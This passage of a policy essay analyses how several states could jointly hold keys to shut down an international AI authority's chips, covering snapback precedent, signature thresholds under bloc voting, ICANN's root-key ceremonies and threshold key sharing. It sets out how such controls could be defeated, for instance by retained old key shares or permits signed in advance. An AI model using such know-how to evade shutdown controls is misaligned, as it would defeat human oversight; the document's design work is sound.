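Russia refused to recognize the result. Its delegate said in the second debate, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran called the attempt null and void. Russia and China argued that the three European states had no standing to use the mechanism, and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, the original expiry date. Most Council members considered the snapback valid.

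The snapback also restored a sanctions committee and authorized a panel of experts, but Russia and China could obstruct both. The committee had no agreed chair. The experts needed approval by consensus, and in April 2026 Russia and China rejected the candidates, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute also delayed the Council's monthly programme and the choice of chairs for its other committees.

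The panel never began work. Russia and China then vetoed an extension of its mandate on 17 September 2026, although eleven members had voted for it (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The sanctions are still in effect, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

The snapback did what its designers intended, because opponents of the sanctions couldn't block their legal return. But carrying out the sanctions took further decisions, some of which needed the opponents' consent. States designing an off-switch should make sure that once a shutdown order has enough signatures, the machines stop without anyone having to appoint a committee or approve a plan.

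If a machine checked the signatures, governments could still argue about whether a shutdown was lawful, but the computers would already be off. The losing side might then withhold money or chips, or leave the authority and build its own system.

States could adapt the snapback for an AI authority by letting any one of nine states file a complaint. The machines would then stop after a fixed time unless six states signed a permit to continue. States would avoid constant renewals because they would only have to sign after a complaint. But someone who seized a data centre could block a complaint as easily as a shutdown order, so this arrangement would suit disputes about the authority's conduct better than a seizure.

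### Stopping part of the system

The more people depend on a system, the more a state can demand in return for agreeing to keep it running, and the less willing other governments will be to stop it. A partial stop reduces both problems.

An authority could combine different chip controls and choose a different default for each part of its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or run at reduced capacity when their licence expires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved that particular job.

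| Part of the system | If the states do nothing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of members' chips | It continues. | A violator would gain from a gap. |
| Ordinary services that share the chips | They continue at a limited scale. | Outsiders depend on them. |
| The authority's most capable models | They stop within days. | A captor would gain from every day of use. |
| New training runs | They don't start. | A delay usually does little harm. |

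Stopping some kinds of work while letting others continue is possible only if the machines can distinguish between them. If a captor can disguise a powerful model as an ordinary service, the states will need to stop everything on those chips.

The states could also stagger the permits. Suppose each permit lasts ten days and a tenth of the machines are due for renewal each day. If the states stop signing, the authority loses a tenth of its capacity per day. A technical fault in the renewal process would show up while nine tenths of the machines were still running. But a complete stop would take ten days, so the states would still need a shutdown order for emergencies.

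A notice period gives users time to move their work elsewhere and governments time to negotiate. The snapback's 30 days gave governments that time, though the 2025 talks failed. Notice is reasonable when states are withdrawing permits over a policy dispute, but it would be a serious mistake after a capture because it would tell the captor how long was left to copy the weights. Letting states withdraw a notice allows a settlement, but it also lets a state threaten a shutdown and demand concessions for calling it off.

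### Starting again

If the authority's staff can restart the machines alone, a shutdown order only pauses them. If a restart requires the states' agreement, the states need to choose the thresholds for stopping and restarting together. Suppose any four of nine states can order a stop and any five can order a restart. Four states could stop the machines, the other five could immediately restart them, and the two groups could repeat this indefinitely.

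To prevent this, the two thresholds must add up to more than the number of states. If a restart needs six signatures, the five states that didn't order the stop are too few to reverse it. The four that did can keep the system off for as long as they stay united. A permit that needs six signatures gives four states the same power.

After a suspected capture, the states should also wait to sign until inspectors have checked the machines, since the captor may have installed new software. They could restart the monitoring first and the most capable models last.

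Ordinary power cuts need a quicker procedure for issuing new permits. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so after every blackout the machines must wait for new permits, even if the old ones had days left. This stops a captor from moving the chips to another building and switching them on again. But if every state must sign each permit, a single state could turn a five-minute power failure into a long shutdown by refusing.

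## Setting the number of keys when states vote in blocs

If nine states hold keys, the number needed to stop the machines should depend on how likely the states are to misuse their keys and how likely they are to use them when they should. It should also depend on whether the states decide independently, because allies who always sign together provide fewer separate safeguards than there are keys.

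### Nine states that decide separately

People who protect bitcoin with several keys face a small version of the same problem. A low threshold makes theft easier, while a high one can lock out an owner who has lost a key. In *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, Ray and Saraswathi (2025) look for the threshold that minimizes the total expected loss from theft and lockout.

The same method works for a shutdown by nine states. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of signing a shutdown order without good reason in any given dispute, and an 80% chance of signing when a shutdown is needed. Suppose also that the states decide independently. Nobody has data on such probabilities, so these figures only illustrate the method.

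If the threshold is three, a wrongful shutdown happens when three or more states misuse their keys. The chance that none does is 0.95⁹, or 63.0%. The chance that exactly one does is 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or 29.9%, and for exactly two it is 36 × 0.05² × 0.95⁷, or 6.3%. These add up to 99.2%, leaving a 0.8% chance of a wrongful shutdown. The other results come from the same formula.

| Signatures needed | Wrongful shutdown | Failed shutdown |
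|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 2.0% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 8.6% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 87% |

On these assumptions, unanimity is hopeless, and so is letting any one state act. To choose among the thresholds in between, the states have to weight each error by its harm multiplied by how often the occasion for it arises. If a failed shutdown and a wrongful one have equal weight, four signatures give the lowest expected harm. If a failed shutdown has between about 3 and 200 times the weight of a wrongful one, three signatures are best, so the states could disagree a good deal about the harms and still settle on three.

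Designers should worry more about the assumption that each state has an 80% chance of signing, because states that fear whoever has captured the authority may be much less willing to sign. A shutdown is less likely to fail for this reason if the threshold is low. If each of nine states has only a 50% chance of signing, a shutdown that needs three signatures fails 9% of the time, and one that needs six fails 75% of the time.

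In Ray and Saraswathi's bitcoin model, better protection against theft justifies a higher threshold because it makes each extra signature a bigger obstacle to the thief. This result doesn't carry over to states. In the nine-state example, if the chance of misuse falls from 5% to 1%, even a threshold of two allows a wrongful shutdown only 0.3% of the time, so the states can lower the threshold to make stopping easier.

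They also treat thresholds with the same ratio, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, as equivalent, and leave the differences to future research. For states the differences are large. If one key out of three is enough for a shutdown, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 14% and the chance of a failed one is 0.8%. Requiring three keys out of nine reduces these to 0.8% and 0.03%. Adding key holders at the same ratio reduces both errors, but only if they decide independently.

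### Nine keys and two decisions

Suppose that the nine states belong to two voting blocs, one of five states and one of four, and that each bloc acts as a single government would. Each bloc has a 5% chance of misusing its keys and an 80% chance of using them when it should. Only three different rules are then possible, however many keys the treaty requires.

| Signatures needed | Who can order a shutdown | Wrongful shutdown | Failed shutdown |
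|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Either bloc | 9.75% | 4% |
| 5 | The bloc of five | 5% | 20% |
| 6 to 9 | Only both together | 0.25% | 36% |

Bloc voting raises the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 0.8% to almost 10% at a threshold of three, and the chance of a failed shutdown from 8.6% to 36% at a threshold of six. When states vote in blocs, raising the threshold from one to four has no effect, because either bloc can supply four signatures on its own.

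This is the worst kind of bloc, in which everyone follows a leader. Allies might instead discuss the evidence, vote among themselves and then all sign or all refuse. If a bloc acts only when at least three of its members are in favour, the chance of a wrongful shutdown at a threshold of three or four is only 0.16%, and the chance of a failed shutdown is 1%. The states should therefore ask whether an ally ever changes the group's decision. Looking only at how often allies vote the same way could mislead them, since governments with similar interests may reach the same conclusion independently.

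The UN Security Council's record suggests that real blocs are somewhere in between. Russia and China acted together over the sanctions on Iran, but China abstained when Russia vetoed the panel on North Korea. Votes in the UN General Assembly are more numerous but harder to interpret. Most of its resolutions aren't binding, so supporting an ally there has few consequences, whereas switching off a valuable computing system could cost a great deal.

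Even partial loyalty to a bloc raises the risk of a wrongful shutdown. If members of the two blocs followed their leaders in half of all disputes and decided separately in the rest, the chance of a wrongful shutdown at a threshold of three would be the average of 9.75% and 0.8%, or about 5%, which is still six times as high as for nine independent states.

### What the Five Eyes could do with five keys

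The founders in MacAskill's plan happen to fall into two groups. The five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership are one short of the six signatures needed to decrypt the model weights. The four chip-supply states (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) can block decryption on their own only if all four refuse.

With a threshold of six keys out of nine, the United States would need the help of five other governments to unlock the weights. If its four intelligence partners always went along with it, it would need to win over only one of the four chip-supply states, such as South Korea or the Netherlands, even if the other three objected.

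A treaty should work even if the Five Eyes act as a bloc, because the United States would probably press its partners hardest in the situation the keys are for. The five countries may not act together, since Britain and Australia joined the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 while Canada and New Zealand did not. Sharing intelligence also doesn't oblige a government to sign an order.

The threshold for the kill switches, which MacAskill leaves open, matters even more in that situation. Suppose the United States has seized the data centres and the other Five Eyes states won't act against it. Each chip-supply state has an 80% chance of signing a shutdown order, as before.

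| Signatures needed | Chance that the four chip-supply states can stop the machines |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 2 | 97% |

A threshold of three is therefore much better than four for these nine founders. It doubles the chance of stopping an American seizure without outside help, and the chance of a wrongful shutdown stays below 1% if the states decide separately. A threshold of two would protect somewhat better against a seizure, but it would let any two governments with a grievance stop the project.

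Votes are separate from keys. In the plan that Forethought published, the United States has 52% of the equity and the other eight founders have 15% together. If those eight had equal shares, the Five Eyes would hold 59.5% of the votes, less than the two thirds needed for major decisions. One reader objected online that the Five Eyes would hold 67% and could make major decisions against everyone else, but 67% is the share of all nine founders.

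The two-thirds rule is still open to doubt, because the plan doesn't make clear whether equity bought by companies, which can't vote, counts towards the total. If companies bought the entire 23% on offer and only the remaining 77% counted, the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. The United States could then pass the vote on a major decision alone, and only the separate consent of six founders would restrain it. Since the draft treaty omits that consent, it should at least define the two-thirds majority as a share of all equity.

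### Measuring a state's power

A state's share of the votes or keys is a poor guide to its influence. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, whose vote in the Council of the European Communities could never affect a result from 1958 to 1972. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so a proposal had either at least 12 votes or at most 10 without Luxembourg, and one more vote made no difference.

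In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed a way to measure a member's influence. The Penrose index is the chance that a member's vote decides the result if every member is equally likely to vote for or against. The American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea in the 1960s, and the Banzhaf index usually means the same numbers scaled to add up to 100%.

The sociologist James Coleman measured a body's power to act as the share of all possible combinations of votes that pass. With nine keyholders, this is 91% if three signatures are enough, 25% if six are needed and 0.2% if all nine are. He also measured a member's power to prevent action, which is the share of winning combinations that would fail without that member, and its power to initiate action, which is the share of losing combinations that would win if it joined.

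If six of nine founders must agree to decrypt the weights and all nine decide separately, a state's signature is decisive when exactly five of the other eight sign. This happens in 56 of the 256 possible combinations of their decisions, so each state's Penrose index is 22%.

If the Five Eyes act as a bloc, they succeed whenever at least one chip-supply state joins them, which happens in 15 of 16 combinations, so the bloc's index is 94%. A chip-supply state is decisive only if the Five Eyes sign and the other three refuse, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/8, or 6%.

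*Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) calculates the power of a state inside a bloc by multiplying the state's power over the bloc's decision by the bloc's power over the final result. If the Five Eyes decide by majority, each member is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, or 37.5%. Multiplying this by the bloc's 94% power over the final result gives each member 35%.

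| How the founders act | Power of each Five Eyes state | Power of each chip-supply state |
|---|---|---|
| All nine separately | 22% | 22% |
| The Five Eyes as a bloc | 35% | 6% |
| Both groups as blocs | 19% | 19% |

The last row assumes that the four chip-supply states also decide by majority and break ties with a coin toss. Neither bloc can then reach six signatures without the other, so each bloc's index is 50%.

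Blocs are hard to prevent because states can gain power by forming them. The Five Eyes states gain by combining, even though the bloc's power (94%) is less than the sum of their separate powers (109%). *Annexations and Alliances*, a study of blocs in the European Council of Ministers, shows more generally that a voluntary bloc can benefit its members even if its power is smaller than that sum. The chip-supply states can then triple their own power by forming a bloc in response. Once both blocs exist, all nine states have less power than they did at the start.

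A serious weakness of power indices is that real governments don't vote at random. *Voting in the European Union* acknowledges that the Banzhaf index measures a member's potential power, not the power it exercises. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how misleading this can be. Its 191 members have votes roughly in line with their economic weight, and some important decisions need 85% of the votes. According to Petróczy, the United States has 16.49%, so the other members together have only 83.51% and can't pass such a decision without it.

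Yet Petróczy's calculations give the United States and Japan the same Banzhaf index, 2.90%, at the 85% threshold, although Japan has only 6.14% of the votes and no veto. If governments voted at random, a proposal would hardly ever reach 85%, and most of the few that did would pass so narrowly that losing any large member would defeat them. But governments often agree, and when all the others support a proposal, the United States can still block it while Japan can't.

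States choosing a threshold should therefore first list which groups can act and which can block. They can then use the indices to find members whose keys hardly matter. The indices also show that a fairer threshold can make it harder to act. Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring IMF members' power closest to their share of the votes, but at 58% only about 26% of all possible combinations of members could pass a decision.

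### A minority switch, a veto for major powers or two inspectors

Published proposals disagree about how many states should be able to stop or start advanced AI. A 2026 plan for an international organization that would control most of the world's advanced computing would let about 30% of its members trigger a remote off-switch. The figure is illustrative, and the plan allows for a higher one, even above 50%. The plan's reason for a low threshold is that no coalition could then protect a dangerous project by conspiring or simply declining to act. A low threshold would also give smaller states real power, while requiring 30% would still keep a handful of governments from abusing the switch.

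The argument works well against a coalition of moderate size. Among nine members, 30% means three states, so a coalition would need seven members to protect a project. The argument is weaker on abuse, because three close allies could use the switch on their own. As a further safeguard, the plan would place the organization's data centres far from cities, so that states with the means could attack them if someone captured the organization. That might deter a captor, but a joint switch is supposed to make such attacks unnecessary.

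Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules for AI chips. In their system, every approver must sign each change. They compare this with a system in which k of n votes are enough and states may have different numbers of votes. They warn that a majority in the second system could act against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that country uses, or by forcing a leading AI developer to share its technology. Each major state would therefore try to get enough votes to block changes on its own.

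A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a decision alone, not n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the threshold. With nine votes and a threshold of six, it needs four, because if it held only three, the other six would be enough to approve the decision.

Aarne and Petrie point out that when every approver has a veto, the one most tolerant of risk effectively decides how strict the rules are, and agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows. They suggest that small states could share one approver's position. If 21 states did this and decided by majority, each would have about an 18% chance of casting the deciding vote on how to use their joint key. A single large approver would have as much influence as all 21 together.

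The Security Council gives a sense of how unequal vetoes make a body. An elected member's vote is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) counts 84 such combinations. By the same method, a permanent member's vote is decisive in 848 combinations, about ten times as many. (The calculation treats an abstention as a vote against, although in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.)

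Aarne and Petrie also see an argument for the supermajority. States may want the power to restrain one country that is becoming too strong, and they might accept the rule if none of them knew which country that would be. This is unlikely with AI, because the United States and China lead the field and each would expect to be the target.

The dispute over vetoes is easier to settle once it is clear what the keys authorize. A veto over new rules or new models is tolerable, but a veto over a shutdown order would be a mistake. If five approvers all had to sign and each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, a needed shutdown would fail 67% of the time. It would fail every time if one of the five had captured the authority and refused to sign.

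Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a medium-sized training run may begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, have approved it in writing. The inspectors check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list, and either can refuse or demand changes. In effect, this is a 2-of-2 threshold, with people instead of cryptographic keys, that gives each of the world's two main blocs a veto over starting a run.

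The same two countries make up the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can later admit other members. The *Summary* of the treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of these two alone. Two rivals are less likely to conspire than two allies, so the rule protects well against reckless training by either side. But other countries would have no key and would be unprotected if Washington and Beijing agreed on something that harmed them.

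Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. In an emergency, its director can also tighten the limits on training at once. The tighter limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. This is sensible, because one official can act quickly but can't make permanent rules. However, the treaty also gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, so a government whose own training run had been paused could apparently veto the pause. The treaty should exempt orders to pause from that veto.

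### Reducing the power of blocs

One remedy is to require signatures from each bloc. Suppose a shutdown needs three signatures, including at least one from the group of five and one from the group of four. The states can build this rule into the key itself by splitting it twice. If all nine states decide separately, a needed shutdown fails only 0.2% of the time. If the groups act as blocs, which is the case the rule is meant for, the failure rate is 36%, because either bloc can prevent the shutdown.

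The European Union uses a requirement of this kind to stop a few large countries from blocking decisions. Most decisions in the Council need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, so they could block any of these decisions if the treaty didn't also require a blocking minority to include at least four members. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) therefore models the system as a combination of three weighted votes. An AI authority that weighted its votes by investment or computing power could set a similar minimum for blocking minorities, so that a few rich members couldn't stop its decisions.

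Choosing the key holders carefully would help more than any voting rule. If the nine states were two blocs of three and three independent states, a threshold of four would mean that neither bloc could order a shutdown without at least one outside signature. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 1.6%, compared with 9.75% for blocs of five and four. The chance of a failed shutdown would be 4.3%, compared with 4%. Replacing three bloc members with independent states would therefore prevent most wrongful shutdowns and cause hardly any additional failures.

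Independent states may be hard to find. Most governments depend on a larger power for trade, weapons or chips, and an unaligned government with a key would immediately become a target for bribes and threats from both blocs. MacAskill's choice of founders makes the project easier to start but gives it few members that are independent of both blocs.

If the keys rotated by lot among a larger number of states, a bloc couldn't count on holding the same keys for ever, but any large bloc would eventually draw enough keys to act alone. Suppose an authority has 18 members, six of them in one bloc, and draws nine key holders for each term. In 31% of draws, the bloc would get at least four keys, enough to order a four-signature shutdown alone. The chance of this happening at least once in five terms is 84%, so a patient government could wait for a favourable draw.

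A limit of three keys per group would prevent any group from ordering a four-signature shutdown alone. The Security Council already reserves its ten elected seats for particular regions. But the states would have to agree on the groups in advance, and alliances change. A treaty signed in 1985 would have put Poland in the Soviet bloc and been out of date within five years. The members should therefore review the groups regularly, and a state that joins a new alliance should expect to lose its key if the alliance already has three.

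Finally, the states can set a different threshold for each act. The following rules would suit nine founders divided into groups of five and four.

| Act | Signatures needed | Fewest refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the machines down | 3 | 7 |
| Restart them before an inspection | 7 | 3 |
| Restart them after an inspection | 6 | 4 |
| Load a new model | 6, with at least two from each group | 3 |

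Any three states could shut down the machines, and the other six couldn't restart them until inspectors had examined the site. After the inspection, the three would need a fourth state to keep the machines off, so a small bloc with a private grievance could cause a delay but not a permanent shutdown. The inspection is the weak point, because if the United States had seized a data centre and kept its four partners on its side, it would need only a favourable report and one more signature to restart the machines. The three states that ordered the shutdown should therefore have the right to choose some of the inspectors.

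## Creating, guarding and replacing the key shares

A rule that lets any three of nine states stop the machines only works if each state still has a working share and nobody else has copied it. An AI authority might run for decades, long enough for officials to retire and for some member governments to fall. One of the best-documented attempts to look after a shared key for that long is for the internet's domain name system, and volunteers from around the world have taken part since 2010.

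### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the site's numerical address in a worldwide directory, the Domain Name System. An attacker who forged the answer could send them to a fake bank. To prevent this, the directory's operators can digitally sign their entries. The operators at each level confirm the keys of the level below, in a chain that starts with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for this key, and its IANA staff look after it.

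Apart from encrypted backups, the private key exists only inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages internally and destroy their contents if someone tries to open them. ICANN keeps them at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (Davies, 2020), by the head of IANA, describes how many people have to cooperate to use a module.

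| People | What they control | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officers (volunteers) | Metal keys to deposit boxes, which contain the smart cards that switch on a module | 3 of the 7 at that site |
| Safe security controller (staff) | The safe containing the modules | 1 |
| Ceremony administrator and internal witness (staff) | The room containing the safes | Both |
| Physical access control manager (staff, off site) | Entry to the outer room | 1 |

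These people meet about four times a year for a ceremony that follows a published script and is streamed live. They use the root key to sign the keys that Verisign, the company that maintains the top level of the directory, will need over the next three months. According to Davies, the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it knows someone has accessed it. IANA (2026) reports that the root key has passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

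IANA creates each new root key at a ceremony. Staff then carry encrypted copies to its other site in sealed bags, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) forbids using the key until every copy has arrived. If they lose track of a bag on the way, they must treat the key as compromised.

Witnesses can check that the staff follow the script, but they can't see what happens inside the module that generates the key. An AI authority's founding states could avoid relying on one device by generating the key jointly, each with its own module. They would need special equipment, because ordinary modules can make a complete signature but, as Porechna points out, can't compute one signer's part of a threshold signature. Someone would have to write the software for this equipment, and the other states would want to inspect the code.

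### How little the key holders can do

iTnews' *The 21 gatekeepers of the web* reports that there are seven officers for each site and another seven people who can help to restore a backup, correcting the popular story that seven people hold the keys to the internet. None of these groups controls the internet, or even the root key.

An officer's metal key opens a box inside ICANN's safe. The smart cards in the boxes all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. The protection openly comes from the safes, the guards and the number of people involved, so nobody mistakes the PIN for a safeguard, as people did with the eight zeros on the Minuteman missiles. Three officers who conspired would still have to get into the building and past the staff.

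The seven recovery share holders each keep a smart card at home or in a bank. Any five can rebuild a key that decrypts the backups of the root key, but the backups are in IANA's safes.

The holders can't stop IANA from signing either. If the officers don't come to a ceremony, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows the staff to drill open the deposit boxes while filming themselves. If both sites are inaccessible, the staff can create a temporary root key somewhere else and publish it.

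The holders are therefore mainly independent witnesses. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from ICANN or Verisign and asks for volunteers who will reassure the wider internet community. The 14 current officers come from 13 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA can require officers to retire after five years, but it replaces no more than one per ceremony under this rule so that experienced people remain.

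This arrangement suits the internet, because a few absent volunteers shouldn't be able to interrupt a service that everyone uses. It would be useless as a check on an AI authority, because the states would have no veto if the authority's staff could drill open the boxes whenever some states were out of reach. An emergency procedure for replacing absent key holders should depend on the other states, not on the staff.

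### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff came to upgrade the lock on a safe and couldn't open it. The lock indicated that they had dialled the right combination, but the bolt didn't move. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that the ceremony was postponed and mentioned moving it to the duplicate site in Virginia. Instead, a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, whose defences against burglars made the job harder. The organizers worried that the officers would have to fly home before he finished. The ceremony took place four days late, but the delay did no harm to the internet because the signatures covered April to June.

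Two months later, the pandemic kept most officers from travelling. IANA had chosen people from all over the world to make a conspiracy difficult, and Davies now called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy". Four officers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles, and IANA produced nine months of signatures at once. It did the same in February 2021, with only seven local staff in the room (Pavez, 2020, *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*).

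Signing in advance would be dangerous for an authority whose machines needed expiring permits to run. If the states signed nine months of permits before a pandemic, refusing to sign more wouldn't stop the machines until those permits ran out, because whoever stored them could release them one after another.

The root key also shows that a careful ceremony is slow. In a serious emergency, IANA expects to hold one 48 to 72 hours after announcing it, according to its *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Someone who had captured a data centre could copy the model weights in far less time. The states could create and renew their shares at ceremonies, but their delegates would need to keep the devices that sign shutdown orders within reach.

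### The election that nobody could count

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, held an online election for its leadership. The voting system encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held a key, all of which were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee permanently lost their key, so nobody could learn who had won. The association reran the election and announced that any two of the three trustees would be able to decrypt future results. It also promised the trustees written instructions for managing their keys.

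Requiring all three trustees to take part prevented two dishonest ones from secretly combining their keys to read people's votes, which the new rule allows. But under the old rule, one lost key was enough to make an election fail. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance that an election fails is 5.9% when all three must take part and 0.12% when two are enough.

A threshold below unanimity still needs regular checks, because a state might lose its share and not say so. According to *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA asks recovery share holders for an annual photograph of the card with a secret phrase. The photograph shows that the holder has the card but not that the card works, so about every five years the holder brings it in for testing or replacement. Key-holding states could test their shares much more often by signing a harmless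 message together. The coordinator would notice a damaged share even if the others could produce a signature without it.

If more than one recovery share goes missing, IANA starts planning to split the recovery key again. Reconstructing the key takes five of the seven shares, so two losses would leave no spare. Even with only four shares left, IANA could make new ones, because its modules still contain the key. States that had never assembled their key would need enough working shares to meet the threshold before they could replace the missing ones.

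### Making stolen shares useless

A patient thief might steal one share this year and another in three years. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Amir Herzberg and three colleagues proposed that the holders regularly replace their shares with new ones for the same key. The old shares can't be combined with the new ones.

In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the key was 13 and the dealer hid it in the polynomial 13 + 5x + 2x², with arithmetic modulo 31. To renew the shares, each state picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and sends every other state one point on it. Suppose these polynomials add up to 4x + 7x². Each state adds the points it receives to its old share.

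| State | Old share | Total added | New share (modulo 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 26 | 9 | 4 |

States 1, 2 and 3 combine their new shares using the same weights as before (3, −3 and 1) and get 3 × 0 − 3 × 5 + 28 = 13, so the key hasn't changed. A thief who stole the first two shares before the renewal and the third afterwards gets 3 × 20 − 3 × 0 + 28 = 88, which is 26 modulo 31 and not the key.

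The thief now has to steal three shares between one renewal and the next. Renewing every week would make this much harder, and the states would never have to change the public key in the machines. The states have to check that every constant term is zero, because a saboteur could otherwise change the key and make all later signatures fail. They can use verifiable sharing for this, as they did when they created the key.

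Renewal also requires every state to erase its old share. Three old shares from the same period still produce the key, no matter how many times the states have renewed their shares since.

### When a member leaves or its government falls

The states can also pass a key to a different group without assembling it, which cryptographers call re-sharing. Suppose state 5 leaves and state 6 joins. States 1, 2 and 3 each split their share among the new members, using a fresh polynomial. Each new member multiplies the pieces from states 1, 2 and 3 by 3, −3 and 1 respectively, then adds the results to get its new share. The key is still 13, because combining the split shares has the same effect as combining the originals. The new group can have a different size and threshold.

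Nobody can force an expelled state to erase its key share. Suppose nine states can order a shutdown with any three signatures, and they expel one member. The other eight re-share the key and promise to erase their old shares. If two of them secretly keep theirs, they and the expelled state can still order a shutdown. With a threshold of six, the expelled state would need five accomplices. A low threshold makes a shutdown more reliable, but it also makes expulsion less reliable because the expelled state needs fewer accomplices.

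The danger grows with time, because after 20 years all nine founders might have left, but any three who had kept their original shares could still stop the machines. An inspector can't prove that a government has no copy of a share, because a share is just a number. The states could reduce the risk by keeping every share in a module that never releases it in readable form and destroying old modules in front of witnesses. IANA already does this with its own modules, and its *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the destruction of four in 2026.

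After a coup in a member state, the remaining members could re-share the key within hours and leave the new rulers with one obsolete share, but they might not agree to do so. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, the UN General Assembly repeatedly postponed a decision on who represented the country, and the ambassador of the overthrown government kept the seat for years.

A treaty should therefore say who can suspend a key. If three states could do so, a bloc might suspend an opponent just before a dispute, so suspension should need more signatures than a shutdown, perhaps six of nine. Cryptography alone wouldn't enforce this, because if any three holders can use a key, any three can also create new shares of it. But they can't make the other holders erase their old shares, which would still work together.

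If a member split into two countries, giving each a full share would turn one vote into two. The treaty could name one successor, as Russia was for the Soviet arsenal, or divide the share so that both successors had to agree. Dividing the share is fairer, but the share would probably be unusable if the two countries were at war.

### Replacing the whole key

Only a new key can make all the old shares useless, and the machines must then accept a new public key. This can be slow, as it is for the internet's address directory, where each of the many servers that look up addresses for users stores a copy of the public root key. The level above can vouch for a replacement for any other key in the directory, but the root has no level above it.

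ICANN had changed the root key only once before 2026. It postponed that change from 2017 to 2018 because its measurements didn't show clearly whether the servers were ready. It created another replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware was nearing the end of its life. IANA created the current key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, and servers that update automatically began to trust it 30 days later.

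The new key signed the root for the first time on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Under IANA's schedule, staff will start deleting it in April, three years after they created the new key.

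An AI authority would have fewer machines and know where they were, so it could replace a key much faster. But it would have to decide which signature the machines should require before accepting a new public key. If the old key's signature is enough, thieves with a threshold of old shares can install their own key. The states could store a second public key in every machine from the start and guard the shares of its private key separately. Davies raises a similar idea for the root and warns that the spare must not be vulnerable to the same disaster as the main key.

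Replacing a key gives much weaker protection if the states use it to encrypt model weights. Someone who copied the encrypted file before the change can still open that copy with the old key, so the states need to control copies of the file as well as the key shares.

### Who holds the share inside a state

ICANN's key holders act as individuals, but a government has to choose an official to hold its share. If the head of government holds the share alone, one frightened or corrupt person could decide how the state uses it. A two-person rule would be safer, but no existing treaty requires one for such a key.

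Security experts already recommend this kind of protection for AI companies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider attackers with the resources of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to prepare. Their draft standard requires two people to authorize critical operations on the most capable models, and two to be present in the most sensitive areas. A share of the off-switch could attract the same attackers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that several parties should approve any enforcement action that uses the tools for checking compliance. That protects against a rogue government, but each government still needs to protect its own share from a rogue official.

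The state could divide its share among three officials and require any two of them to use it. If each has a 90% chance of being available in an emergency, and their absences are independent, at least two will be available 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single official and 81% for a rule that requires two specific officials. The three should work for different ministries, so that no minister can give orders to two of them.

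Other states would find it hard to check any of this. They could insist on a module that needs two cards, but a president could keep both cards in his desk. Unannounced tests that required the officials to appear on video from separate offices would make this harder to hide.

### Constants that nobody could explain

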